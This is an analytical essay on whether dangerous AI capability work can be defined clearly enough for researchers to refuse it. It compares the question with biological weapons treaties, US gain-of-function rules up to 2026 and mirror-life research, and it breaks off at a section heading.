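# Can dangerous AI capability work be defined sharply enough for researchers to refuse it?

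## What a line must do before researchers can refuse to cross it

A refusal line is a stated boundary between work a researcher will and will not do. Biologists have one against turning disease into a weapon, and a treaty also bans such weapons. Whether AI researchers could have one against work that makes AI systems dangerous depends largely on whether anyone can say which work it would rule out.

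Two requests show the difficulty. A military officer asks a microbiologist to help turn anthrax into a weapon. She knows what he wants, so will any colleague she tells, and she could explain a refusal in one sentence. A manager asks an engineer at an AI company to make a training run, the computation that produces an AI system, 10% cheaper. Such requests are routine. The saving may lead to a cheaper coding assistant or to a stronger system that could help somebody break into a hospital's computers, and quite possibly to both, because one system can do both jobs. An engineer who had sworn off dangerous work would see nothing to object to in the request.

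### Basic terms

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with the program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Engineers start with random weights and launch a training run, which adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs improve. The language models behind chatbots are trained in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and picks up grammar, facts and some reasoning along the way. Post-training is everything after that, including practice on tasks, examples of good replies and feedback on conduct, and it makes the text predictor useful for practical work.

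Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The largest runs take more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion). A common rule of thumb estimates the total as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of pieces of text in the training data. Scaling means increasing these quantities, and prediction improves fairly regularly as they grow. Cheaper computation therefore makes stronger models possible, since cutting the cost of a run by 10% lets the same budget cover about 11% more training.

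A capability is what a model can do when someone tries to get it to do it, not what people use it for. A model that can find flaws in software has that capability whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. This makes the capability dual-use, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser, that can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

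### The sceptical argument

With these terms in hand, the case against any refusal line for AI takes three steps.

1. A norm of refusal can hold only if the people who are to refuse can recognize the line when they reach it.
2. Work that raises dangerous capability mostly looks, to the person doing it, like work that raises useful capability.
3. So no norm of refusing dangerous capability work can hold.

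The claim about resemblance draws on evidence that a model's abilities tend to rise together, and we can accept it for now, but the sceptic's conclusion does not follow. The claim covers most dangerous projects, not all of them, and if one in ten is unmistakable, researchers could at least refuse that one. They also don't have to judge danger directly. They could use a simpler criterion that coincides with danger often enough, as a speed limit stands in for a rule against careless driving. The conclusion would follow only if there were also no clear cases and no usable proxy for danger.

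### How much clarity a norm needs

The remaining premise, about recognition, sounds like common sense. Lawyers, economists and scholars of war have studied versions of it, and their work mostly supports it, though in a narrower form.

Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by when their content is decided, which is before people act for a rule and afterwards for a standard. "Drive no faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, and the driver learns what it meant when a judge decides. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to apply, because everyone has to predict how an adjudicator would judge their conduct, and the adjudicator then has to judge it. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to comply with a rule when they can easily tell how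 it applies to what they are about to do. The drawback is that a rule will prohibit some harmless acts and allow some harmful ones.

"Do no work that recklessly advances dangerous capability" is a standard, and a weak one, because there is no court to decide what counts as reckless or dangerous. "Do no work on a training run above a stated number of FLOP" is a rule. An engineer can apply it by asking how big the run is, but it may not forbid the right things.

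In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) considered the harder case in which people must settle on a limit without being able to negotiate. He thought they converge on focal points, outcomes that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to expect them. One example is poison gas, which armies did not use in the Second World War, under what he considered a largely tacit agreement. A limit of "no gas" avoided the questions of how much, where and against whom that "some gas" would have raised. In Korea the working limit on weapons separated atomic bombs from all others, and Schelling doubted that any limit on the size of atomic bombs could have replaced it. He concluded that the terms of a tacit agreement must differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree.

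Researchers at rival companies who would like to hold back, but have no pledge or treaty to sign, are in a similar position because each has to guess where the others will stop. If Schelling is right, they can't coordinate on "somewhat less capability research". But in passages from his later book *Arms and Influence*, reprinted in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), he observed that lines of latitude are merely lines on a map, "but they are on everybody's map". He also granted that a small nuclear bomb may do no more damage than an equal weight of ordinary explosive, but insisted that the distinction restrains governments anyway, because everyone recognizes it and expects everyone else to. So a line can work without closely tracking the harm, provided it is conspicuous. A round number might do, if enough people already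 had it in mind.

The international lawyer Thomas Franck, in *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, called a text's ability to convey a clear message its determinacy, and illustrated it with two definitions of the continental shelf. A 1958 convention put the edge of the shelf at a depth of 200 metres, or beyond that as far as anyone could exploit the seabed's resources. The edge therefore moved outward whenever drilling improved, and Franck thought that in a sense the convention had "established no rule at all". The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea used distances in nautical miles, the thickness of sedimentary rock and a line joining points 2,500 metres deep. Although this definition is much harder to read, it is also much harder to dispute. For Franck, being hard to dispute is what counts, because a government can escape an elastic rule by interpreting it generously, without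 having to break it.

The 1982 definition of the continental shelf would never have emerged as one of Schelling's focal points, but diplomats had years to negotiate it and courts can apply it. A line can be complicated if people can agree on its content in writing beforehand, but it needs to be simple if they have to guess at one another's intentions.

None of this shows that people obey clear norms more than unclear ones, and the political scientist Jeffrey Legro doubted that they do. *Which Norms Matter?* (1997) compares three prohibitions in place when the Second World War began: on submarine attacks against merchant ships, on bombing civilians, and on using gas. Legro rated each norm's robustness by how specific it was, how long it had lasted and how widely governments accepted it. He found that robustness predicted restraint poorly. The submarine rules were exact, even requiring a captain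 to get a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking it, yet both Germany and the United States abandoned them. Legro found that each military organization's culture, meaning its settled idea of how to fight, predicted restraint better. The British navy, which expected battleships to decide a war at sea, was slower than the German navy to let its submarines attack merchant ships freely.

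Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, reports a similarly uneven record across the century. States have generally kept the chemical weapons treaties, limits on targeting civilians have generally failed, and rules about prisoners have worked in some wars and not in others. The success with gas fits Schelling's theory but is weak evidence for it, because fear of retaliation in kind would also have stopped states from using gas, and Schelling himself attributed much of the restraint to that fear.

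Legro's finding weakens the hope that people will obey a line because it is sharp more than it weakens the premise that they must be able to recognize the line to obey it. A captain who could not tell a merchant ship from a warship could not have kept the submarine rules even if he had wanted to. A clear line makes compliance possible, but the motive to comply has to come from elsewhere. An AI company that defined success only as building a stronger model would put the kind of pressure Legro describes on any line, however well worded.

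### Vague lines and empty ones

The sceptic may reply that "dangerous capability work" is worse than unclear, because it shades into ordinary work by steps too small to notice. This is an old puzzle in philosophy. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one more grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so even a million grains do not make a heap. Similarly, a single 10% saving in training costs does not turn a harmless training programme into a dangerous one, and neither does the next. But after twenty-two such savings, a run costs about a tenth of what it did (0.9^22 ≈ 0.098), and the company can train with about ten times the computation for the same money. An engineer who agreed to each request for a saving would never have reached one that looked like the moment to stop. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington has noticed the same trap in dieting, where one more chocolate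 never makes a difference worth caring about.

The puzzle proves less than the sceptic needs. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, explains that a word is vague when it has borderline cases. Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, but some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. A word is empty when nothing clearly falls under it. It is easy to confuse vagueness with emptiness in an argument about AI, but only emptiness would make a norm useless. If nobody were clearly bald, a promise not to employ bald men would have no content. Since Picasso clearly is, someone who has made that promise can keep it by not employing him, even while people disagree about men with thinning hair.

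The heap puzzle cannot show that a vague word applies to nothing, because it depends on clear cases. *Sorites Paradox* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists conditions for the puzzle, including that the word must be true of the first item in the series and false of the last. The conclusion that a million grains are not a heap is troubling only because they plainly are one. The entry describes four broad responses to the puzzle. The most drastic declares vague words incoherent or empty, but most theorists look instead for a fault in the reasoning.

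Philosophers disagree about how vague words work, but two of their theories support much the same policy for refusing work. Supervaluationists hold that there are many acceptable ways to make a vague word precise, and that a sentence is true only if it is true on all of them. A researcher could therefore refuse whatever counts as dangerous on every reasonable way of making the term precise. Epistemicists hold that a vague word has an exact boundary that nobody can locate, so people can't know that the word applies to cases too close to it. This also supports refusing the clear cases and keeping a margin. A blunter solution, when danger increases gradually, is to pick a number, as legislators do when they set an age of adulthood even though nobody changes much overnight.

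Some requests are clearly for dangerous capability work, such as a request to train a model to extort money from hospitals. But hardly anyone at an established laboratory ever gets such a request, so a norm that covered only clear cases could be followed consistently and still prevent very little. The worry about AI is that clear cases are few and most of the danger comes from work that falls between the clearly harmless and the clearly dangerous.

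### Six tests

A line can therefore be sharp and useless, or apt and impossible to apply. A usable one has to pass six tests.

1. It is known in advance. A researcher can find out where the line runs before she takes the job, and does not have to wait for a verdict on what she did.
2. It is decidable by the person at the desk. She can apply it with facts she has. "Refuse to help build any model that will do more harm than good" fails, because nobody at any desk knows that.
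3. It is shared by peers. Other researchers put the line in the same place, and she knows that they do.
4. It is fitted to the harm. Most of what it forbids is dangerous, and it forbids most of what is dangerous.
5. It is hard to relabel around. An employer cannot bring a project over to the permitted side by describing it differently.
6. It is lasting. Some years of technical progress do not leave it in the wrong place.

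Sharing a line with other researchers strengthens the norm as well as making refusal more comfortable. *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation*, a study of how disputes change norms, treats a norm as stronger when its expectations are clearer and when more of the relevant actors hold them.

Much of the trouble starts when people relabel what they are doing so that a prohibition no longer seems to cover it. Franck (1988), in *Legitimacy in the International System*, describes a line that withstood this. When Nicaragua sued the United States in the 1980s over the mining of its harbours, American lawyers seemed to have a sure way out of the case. The United States had reserved the right to keep "domestic" matters out of the International Court of Justice, and to decide for itself which matters were domestic. The lawyers never used this right, and lost on weaker arguments. Franck thinks they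 could not face telling fifteen judges that explosions in a Nicaraguan harbour were a domestic affair. The meaning of "domestic" was too clear to stretch that far. Other prohibitions are challenged before they are even agreed. Franck recalls that during the drafting of the 1979 convention against taking hostages, several delegations wanted to protect only "innocent" hostages, and Tanzania proposed an exemption for recognized liberation movements. Either change would have let a hostage-taker keep his hostages and argue that the ban did not cover his case.

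Meeting one test can also make another harder to meet. A simple line is easier to share but will usually fit the harm less well. Vagueness can also be useful. Franck conceded that the loose wording of 1958 left room for advances in technology, and a line with exact figures may become outdated in a field that moves quickly.

A researcher who only wants to avoid doing harmful work herself doesn't need a line that meets every requirement on the list. She needs one that she can apply herself and that matches what she considers harmful. Knowing the line in advance will help her resist temptation, but she can also judge requests as they arrive and redraw the line later. Her colleagues don't have to agree with it. She achieves her aim by declining, even if the company gives the task to someone else.

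Researchers who want to prevent the work itself need their colleagues to refuse too, and in that case all six tests apply. Each refuser risks her job and wants to know that others will take the same risk at the same point. Schelling described this problem in his remarks on spontaneous revolt. People need a signal so plain that everyone can be sure everyone else reads it the same way, because their safety depends on acting in large numbers. Such restraint does occur without police. Franck began in 1988 with the surprising fact that most states keep most international rules much of the time, though very little compels them to. But states are few and have diplomats to talk to one another, whereas AI researchers are many, change employers, and often may not discuss their projects with outsiders.

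### Five researchers

Any proposed line must let people in specific jobs tell whether their work crosses it. The five people here are invented, but their jobs are real, and each could honestly explain what good the work does.

- The engineer speeds up training code. He spends his days finding out why expensive chips sit idle during a training run, and rewriting the software so that they do not.
- The builder of practice tasks makes exercises for coding agents. She takes a piece of software, breaks it or removes a feature, and writes the automatic checks that decide whether an agent has repaired it, so that a model in post-training can attempt the exercise thousands of times.
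- The evaluator measures dangerous abilities. He tries to get a new model to break into test computers or give real help with a biological weapon, and reports how far it got to the people who decide on its release.
- The alignment researcher works on getting models to do what people intend. Her current method trains a model to check its own reasoning and follow instructions more faithfully, and it also makes the model more useful to paying customers.
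- The protein scientist trains a model on the sequences and structures of known proteins, so that it can propose new ones with a chosen shape or function. He sends the promising designs to a laboratory, in the hope of finding new drugs and industrial enzymes.

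## How sharp the line against weaponizing pathogens is

The treaty behind the microbiologist's refusal is the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. In Article I, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also give up equipment designed to deliver such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". The treaty contains no list of forbidden germs. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the United Nations disarmament office, 189 states have joined.

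The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 works in much the same way. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner intends it for "purposes not prohibited under this Convention", such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against poison gas, and holds only types and amounts that fit those purposes. The treaty also lists chemicals, but inspectors use the lists to decide what to monitor. An unlisted poison is still a chemical weapon if somebody makes it to kill people. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion, because the treaties ban materials by their intended use and not by name.

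### Purpose instead of a list

Botulinum toxin, which certain soil bacteria make, shows the advantage of this approach. The toxin stops nerves from signalling to muscles. Doctors inject a few billionths of a gram of it, best known as Botox, to calm spasms, prevent migraines or smooth wrinkles. It is also one of the most poisonous substances known. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq made about 19,000 litres of it in concentrated form and loaded some into bombs and missile warheads. A list of banned substances would have had to either include the toxin and take a medicine away from patients, or omit it and leave Iraq's stockpile legal.

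Under the general purpose criterion, an inspector considers whether any peaceful use would explain the amount and form of a toxin. Medical use would explain small vials in a clinic's refrigerator, but not 19,000 litres of toxin or a warhead filled with it. The amount and form are evidence of purpose, so an outsider doesn't have to rely only on the owner's word.

A list would also have gone out of date. Biologists first spliced genes from different organisms in the early 1970s, as governments were signing the treaty, and a state could soon have got around any list by making a germ that was not on it. The drafters instead covered agents "whatever their origin or method of production", which includes organisms that nobody had imagined in 1972.

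The criterion is a standard in Kaplow's terms, because someone has to judge afterwards whether an amount was justified. The microbiologist can still apply it at her desk, because it depends on what the work is for, and the officer has told her. She would have more trouble if he had lied. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that passed for a civilian maker of medicines. Research on defence against such weapons, which the treaty permits, also adds some ambiguity. But the difficulty in these cases is finding out the purpose, and a scientist who knows it is seldom in doubt about the line. The Harvard Sussex Program even thought the criterion definite enough for criminal law. In *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (1998), it published a draft convention that would have made work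 on biological and chemical weapons an international crime, with definitions modelled on the two treaties.

### Dangerous organisms made for peaceful reasons

The treaty leaves a large gap. Purpose is the only test in Article I, so a scientist who creates a more dangerous germ for a peaceful reason has not developed a weapon.

In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had made such a germ by accident. They were trying to control mice by making them infertile, and had added a gene for an immune signal to mousepox, a relative of smallpox. The altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox and many that had been vaccinated. The team had no interest in weapons, but someone who wanted to defeat the smallpox vaccine could have learned something from its paper.

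Biologists had met a version of this problem a generation earlier. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with new gene-splicing methods, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from tumour viruses. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what should follow. They left biological weapons off the agenda. They ranked experiments by apparent risk, required stricter laboratory precautions for the riskier ones, and postponed a few altogether, including the splicing of genes from the most dangerous pathogens. So most of the lines drawn at Asilomar governed how to do an experiment rather than whether to do it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned the outcome into guidelines in 1976. Fifty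 years later, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed to replace them with a policy for all biohazards.

After the mousepox paper and the anthrax letters of 2001, a committee of the US National Academies under the geneticist Gerald Fink tried to identify which experiments needed extra scrutiny. Its 2004 report listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern": those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a germ resistant to useful drugs, make it more virulent, make it spread more easily, change which species it infects, help it evade detection, or help somebody turn it into a weapon. Only the last mentions weapons. The committee wanted experts to review such experiments before they began, but did not propose to forbid them.

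In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets. H5N1 rarely spreads from person to person but has killed about half of the people known to have caught it. The scientists wanted to learn which mutations health officials should watch for in wild viruses. In January 2012, after an outcry, 39 flu researchers declared a voluntary pause on work that would make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They had planned to pause for 60 days, but Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they did not resume until January 2013.

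Scientists have refused work of this kind, at least for a year. It helped that the pause covered one property of one virus, and that the people who did such work were few enough to sign a single letter.

### Attempts at a definition

Governments needed a definition that would work for everyone else. The term "gain-of-function research" was too broad for regulators, who wanted to single out the dangerous work. It refers to any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger property, which includes altering bacteria to make insulin, as drug companies have done.

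A US policy of March 2012 used a different term, "dual-use research of concern", for research that one could expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies "that could be directly misapplied" to pose a significant threat to health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The definition is loose, but two lists limited which projects agencies had to review. A project had to involve one of 15 named agents and toxins, among them H5N1 and botulinum toxin, and it also had to be capable of producing one of seven effects adapted from Fink's list. A scientist could quickly check whether she worked with a listed agent. The drawback, which the treaty's drafters had avoided, was that the list left out some dangerous pathogens, such as the SARS virus.

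In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the government stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS. It lifted the halt in 2017 with guidance that defined pathogens by their properties instead of by name. The guidance covered enhanced versions of any pathogen "likely highly transmissible and likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread" in humans and also likely to be highly virulent. It exempted strains made while developing vaccines. This definition would not go out of date as a list of names could, but it required scientists to predict how an organism that did not yet exist would behave in people and to decide what probability counted as "likely".

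The difference between this definition and the ordinary meaning of the words led to a political dispute in 2021. Senator Rand Paul accused Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH's institute for infectious diseases, of having funded gain-of-function research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan. Fauci replied that qualified staff had examined the experiments and found that they did not meet the government's definition. Each could be right in his own sense of the term, which suggests that it is a poor basis for a line that scientists are supposed to share.

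The White House tried again on 6 May 2024 with new rules, which The Dispatch's *New U.S. Rules for Dangerous Pathogen Research, Explained* describes for general readers. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* reported that they covered more experiments than before but were narrower than a proposal that had alarmed many scientists. The rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Reason (2025) reported that September that the order's deadlines had passed without a new policy.

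### The 2026 definition

The replacement came in July 2026. The US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ends federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, defined as work with a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent more harmful;
2. disrupting a helpful immune response to it, or the protection a vaccine gives;
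3. making it resistant to useful treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or rebuilding an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

The work must also be such that it "could result in significant negative societal consequences", for example an uncontrolled outbreak that overwhelms hospitals.

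These outcomes come almost word for word from the 2012 policy, where they applied to 15 agents and a match led to a review. In 2026 they apply to any microorganism or toxin capable of causing harm, and a match ends the funding. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research.

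An official summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), calls the result "a single, clear standard". It is a standard in Kaplow's sense, but its clarity is doubtful. Suppose a tuberculosis researcher grows the bacterium in low doses of a new drug to find out which mutations make it resistant. Producing resistance to a useful treatment is on the list, so whether the definition covers her experiment depends on how bad the consequences could be for society. According to a footnote, the benefit of research that contributes to new medical countermeasures should count against those consequences. She may therefore have to do a cost-benefit analysis of her experiment to find out whether the definition covers it.

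She also has to estimate probabilities. An experiment with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome loses its funding if the consequences could be serious enough. One that "could potentially" lead to such an outcome may go ahead once an independent board has confirmed that the ban does not cover it. The policy puts no number on either phrase. Its only guidance is that research has the potential for an outcome if specialists would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". The lead scientist must make this judgement herself and attest to it in writing. If work already under way turns out to be possibly dangerous gain-of-function research, she must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. She can lose federal funding for up to five years if she fails to recognize and report such work.

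Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, thought the policy could prove anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive in practice, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology objected that shutting down broadly defined categories of research would impede the response to future outbreaks (ASM, 2026). Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in doing the research safely (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

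The early results give the critics some support. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), reports that the government paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills a great many people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to be the subject of half of the world's most dangerous experiments. Some of the paused work was on antibodies. The article also quotes Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, who thought the policy was meant to discourage all infectious-disease research. Whatever the intent, a vague rule with a five-year penalty gives scientists a reason to avoid any work that might break it.

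In late 2026 much still depends on how agencies interpret the definition. The policy gave them until mid-November to issue guidance to research institutions, and some arrangements are not due until mid-January 2027. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and the reviews are in place. The policy applies to federally funded research and to institutions that take federal money, while purely private laboratories are only "strongly encouraged" to follow it.

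### Mirror life

Biologists agreed much more easily about mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules of life could come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things almost always use left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and right-handed sugars, including the sugar in DNA. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Immune defences, most antibiotics and the viruses that infect bacteria work by binding to molecules of the usual handedness, so a mirror bacterium might escape all of them and spread through people, crops and wild ecosystems.

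*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia in February 2019 to suggest daring projects for the US National Science Foundation, and that mirror bacteria were a favourite. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about them in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) quotes their conclusion that mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards, "should not be created" unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

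One of the signatories, Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been trying to build a mirror cell but stopped after studying the risks. She later told *Nature* that ordinary biology could provide every benefit of mirror biology (quoted in Bellard, 2025).

Others soon took up the warning. At a conference at the Institut Pasteur in June 2025, the chair of the institute's ethics committee declared that research to create mirror life "should not be pursued". The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders ruled out paying for it. Under the 2026 federal policy, creating mirror organisms counts as dangerous gain-of-function research. The warning has also become the model for a proposed pledge by AI researchers to stop work.

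Adamala and her colleagues gave up a real project, but the field gave up rather little. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, notes that no group is known to be building a mirror organism, although the EU, the United States and China had funded work towards one, some of it as recently as 2019. Experts estimate that the technical problems would take another 10 to 30 years to solve. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported that mirror organisms were still hypothetical in November 2026, when no company had one to sell and no patient was waiting for one.

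### How far back the line should go

The agreement covers the finished organism. It doesn't extend to the steps that lead there, and scientists have argued about these since 2025.

But the early steps toward a mirror cell are useful. Chemists make mirror-image proteins and DNA because the body breaks them down slowly and the immune system tends not to react to them, both useful qualities in a drug. Separately, biologists are trying to assemble an ordinary cell from its parts to learn how cells work. Building a mirror cell would require both kinds of knowledge, but few people would call either kind of research dangerous in itself.

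In *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, Devaraj, Isaacs and colleagues complained that the *Science* article left this part undefined, although Devaraj and Isaacs had belonged to the group that prepared it. One could read the article as permitting all work up to the point where making a mirror bacterium is almost trivial, or as forbidding anything that might one day help someone make one, which would end up banning biochemistry.

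They looked for a better place to stop, starting with lines drawn in other fields. Gene editing has a strong one, between changing the cells of a living person and changing cells whose DNA passes to descendants. It has held for about 50 years, partly because anybody can understand it. A proposal to permit gene editing only for "serious" disease is weaker, because people disagree about whether deafness is serious. A rule against mixing human cells into the embryos of animals above some level of intelligence is also weaker, because any particular level would be arbitrary. They think a good barrier must separate the two sides clearly and have moral weight.

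For mirror life they offered five candidates, from early to late:

1. building an ordinary ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, from scratch;
2. building a mirror ribosome;
3. enclosing mirror machinery in a membrane or cell wall;
4. making a mirror cell that can reproduce in the laboratory;
5. making one that can reproduce outside it.

They did not insist on any of these, but they thought the mirror ribosome was a promising step to prohibit for now. A mirror cell cannot work without one, and a scientist who had built one would almost certainly know it. Stopping at ordinary ribosomes would rule out a lot of harmless biology, while a scientist who had an enclosed set of mirror machinery would already be close to a cell.

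Ting Zhu, the chemist best placed to cross that line, disagrees. He works at Westlake University in Hangzhou and has been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016. In *Nature*, Zhu (2025) argued that restrictions on such research would be premature, because a mirror organism is well beyond present science. His group needed nearly four years to synthesize a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and a mirror cell would require hundreds or thousands of components, correctly folded and assembled. Nobody can yet build a self-replicating cell even from ordinary parts. A mirror ribosome could greatly speed up the search for new drugs by producing large quantities of mirror-image peptides, which are short chains of amino acids.

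Zhu would put the checkpoint at the first ordinary self-replicating cell assembled from biological parts. A mirror version would be much harder to make, so he thinks governments would still have time to write rules after that. Other people would reach this line, and his own project could continue in the meantime. That does not make him wrong, but his argument relies on guessing that governments would use the time well and that nobody will find a shortcut. The *Science* paper had described one possible shortcut, converting an ordinary cell into a mirror cell step by step, but Zhu sees too little evidence that it would work.

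How much a line at the mirror ribosome would achieve depends on how hard the remaining steps to a living mirror cell are, and the experts don't know. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the National Academies' record of a September 2025 workshop, reports that the speaker Andrew Ellington thought a mirror ribosome might be a red line. He worried about combining it with a known test-tube kit of purified parts that makes proteins. If the mirror kit could copy itself, someone might put it inside a membrane and be well on the way to a cell. James Smith, of a non-profit set up to study mirror life, asked for unambiguous technical milestones at which scientists would stop and reassess. Other speakers thought there might be large obstacles between a mirror ribosome and a living cell. In February 2026 the WHO still described the mirror ribosome as a red line "for some scientists", and the question of which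 enabling technologies to avoid, if any, as open.

### The three lines compared

The table applies the six tests to each biological line.

| Test | Weaponizing a pathogen | Dangerous gain-of-function research | Creating a mirror organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | Yes, since 1972 | Partly; the US definition keeps changing | Yes |
| Decidable at the desk | Yes, for anyone who knows the purpose | Often not; it requires a forecast | Yes for the organism, not for earlier steps |
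| Shared by peers | Yes, almost everywhere | No | Largely for the organism, not for earlier steps |
| Fitted to the harm | Yes for weapons; it leaves out accidents | Disputed in both directions | Yes, if the warning is right about the danger |
| Hard to relabel around | Fairly; secrecy and "defence" are the ways out | No | Yes; chemists can measure handedness |
| Lasting | Yes | No; rewritten several times since 2012 | Probably, but the remaining steps will get easier |

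The lines on weapons and on mirror organisms work well for different reasons. Someone asked to make a weapon can judge the work by its purpose, even if vaccine makers use the same germ and methods every day. Someone asked to make a mirror organism can judge by the product, which is unmistakable, because the signatories think nobody should make one for any reason. A scientist who wants to avoid dangerous gain-of-function research can't rely on either test, because her purpose is usually good and her product is an ordinary germ with somewhat more of a property it already had.

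Most AI capability work is like that too. An engineer who speeds up training code has a peaceful purpose, as Fouchier did, so a ban on hostile purposes would not cover the work. In both fields, the same result can be useful and dangerous. The ferret virus revealed which mutations to look for, but it might also have escaped. A model that finds software flaws can likewise help people fix them or exploit them. Researchers in both fields would also have to predict what they will create and judge how much of an increase is too much.

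If anything, the virologist's task is easier than the engineer's. Few biologists do experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and when the US government decided to pause such projects in 2025, it identified 40. The virologist also knows which property of which organism she is changing. The engineer makes it cheaper to train the next model, whatever abilities it turns out to have, and usually can't tell which of those abilities, if any, his work will make dangerous.

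AI researchers could draw a line like the one against mirror organisms only around something that they could recognize on sight, that nobody had yet built, and whose benefits people could get in another way. Today's frontier models fail at least the last two conditions, since companies already sell them and customers rely on them. Mirror organisms met all three conditions, yet biologists who agreed about the organism disagreed about the steps leading to it. Most of the work is in those steps, and researchers would have to refuse at that stage for a refusal to come early enough to matter.

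Of the five researchers, only the evaluator and the protein scientist come near a biological line. The evaluator tries to get a model to help with a biological weapon, but he does it to prevent one, and the treaty allows for protective purposes. The protein scientist is looking for drugs and enzymes, so he is not weaponizing anything either. The 2026 policy does not ban purely computational research, even when a scientist uses it to design new forms of biological agents, unless a foreign entity on the government's list of concern takes part. The policy begins to apply when a proposal includes plans to produce a designed agent and the result could count as dangerous gain-of-function research. The protein scientist can therefore train his model and generate designs without crossing the line, but he has to consider whether the policy applies before he sends a design to the laboratory.

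## Why dangerous AI capabilities are hard to separate from useful ones

The sceptic's second premise was that work which raises dangerous capability mostly looks, to the person doing it, like work that raises useful capability. People often defend it by calling AI "dual-use by default". That phrase runs together three claims:

- Shared model: the same model serves good and bad users.
- Shared skill: the same skill serves good and bad ends.
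- Shared research: the same research raises all of a model's skills at once.

Researchers can separate dangerous capability work from the rest of their work unless the same research produces all of a model's skills. If different skills come from different work, a researcher can recognize when she is building a dangerous one and decline, even if that skill also has good uses and the model has many harmless skills. She may sacrifice a lot by declining. But if all skills come from the same work, she can avoid building the dangerous ones only by giving up the useful ones too.

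### One model, two products

Anthropic says that two products it released in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, are the same underlying model. Fable is available to the public, while Mythos, which has some of the safeguards lifted, was released to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. When a Fable user asks about certain topics in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that lacks the reasoning ability to complete the riskiest requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic tuned these safeguards cautiously and admits that they sometimes catch harmless requests, but on average they activate in fewer than 5% of sessions.

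The company kept the arrangement for version 5.1, which Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) covered in September. The company kept it again in November for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

So a company can roughly separate good users from bad ones without separating any skills. The distinction between Fable and Mythos helps the people who decide on access, but an engineer who speeds up training code can't use it to decide which work to refuse, because the time he saved went into the single training run that produced both.

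### A drug-discovery model in reverse

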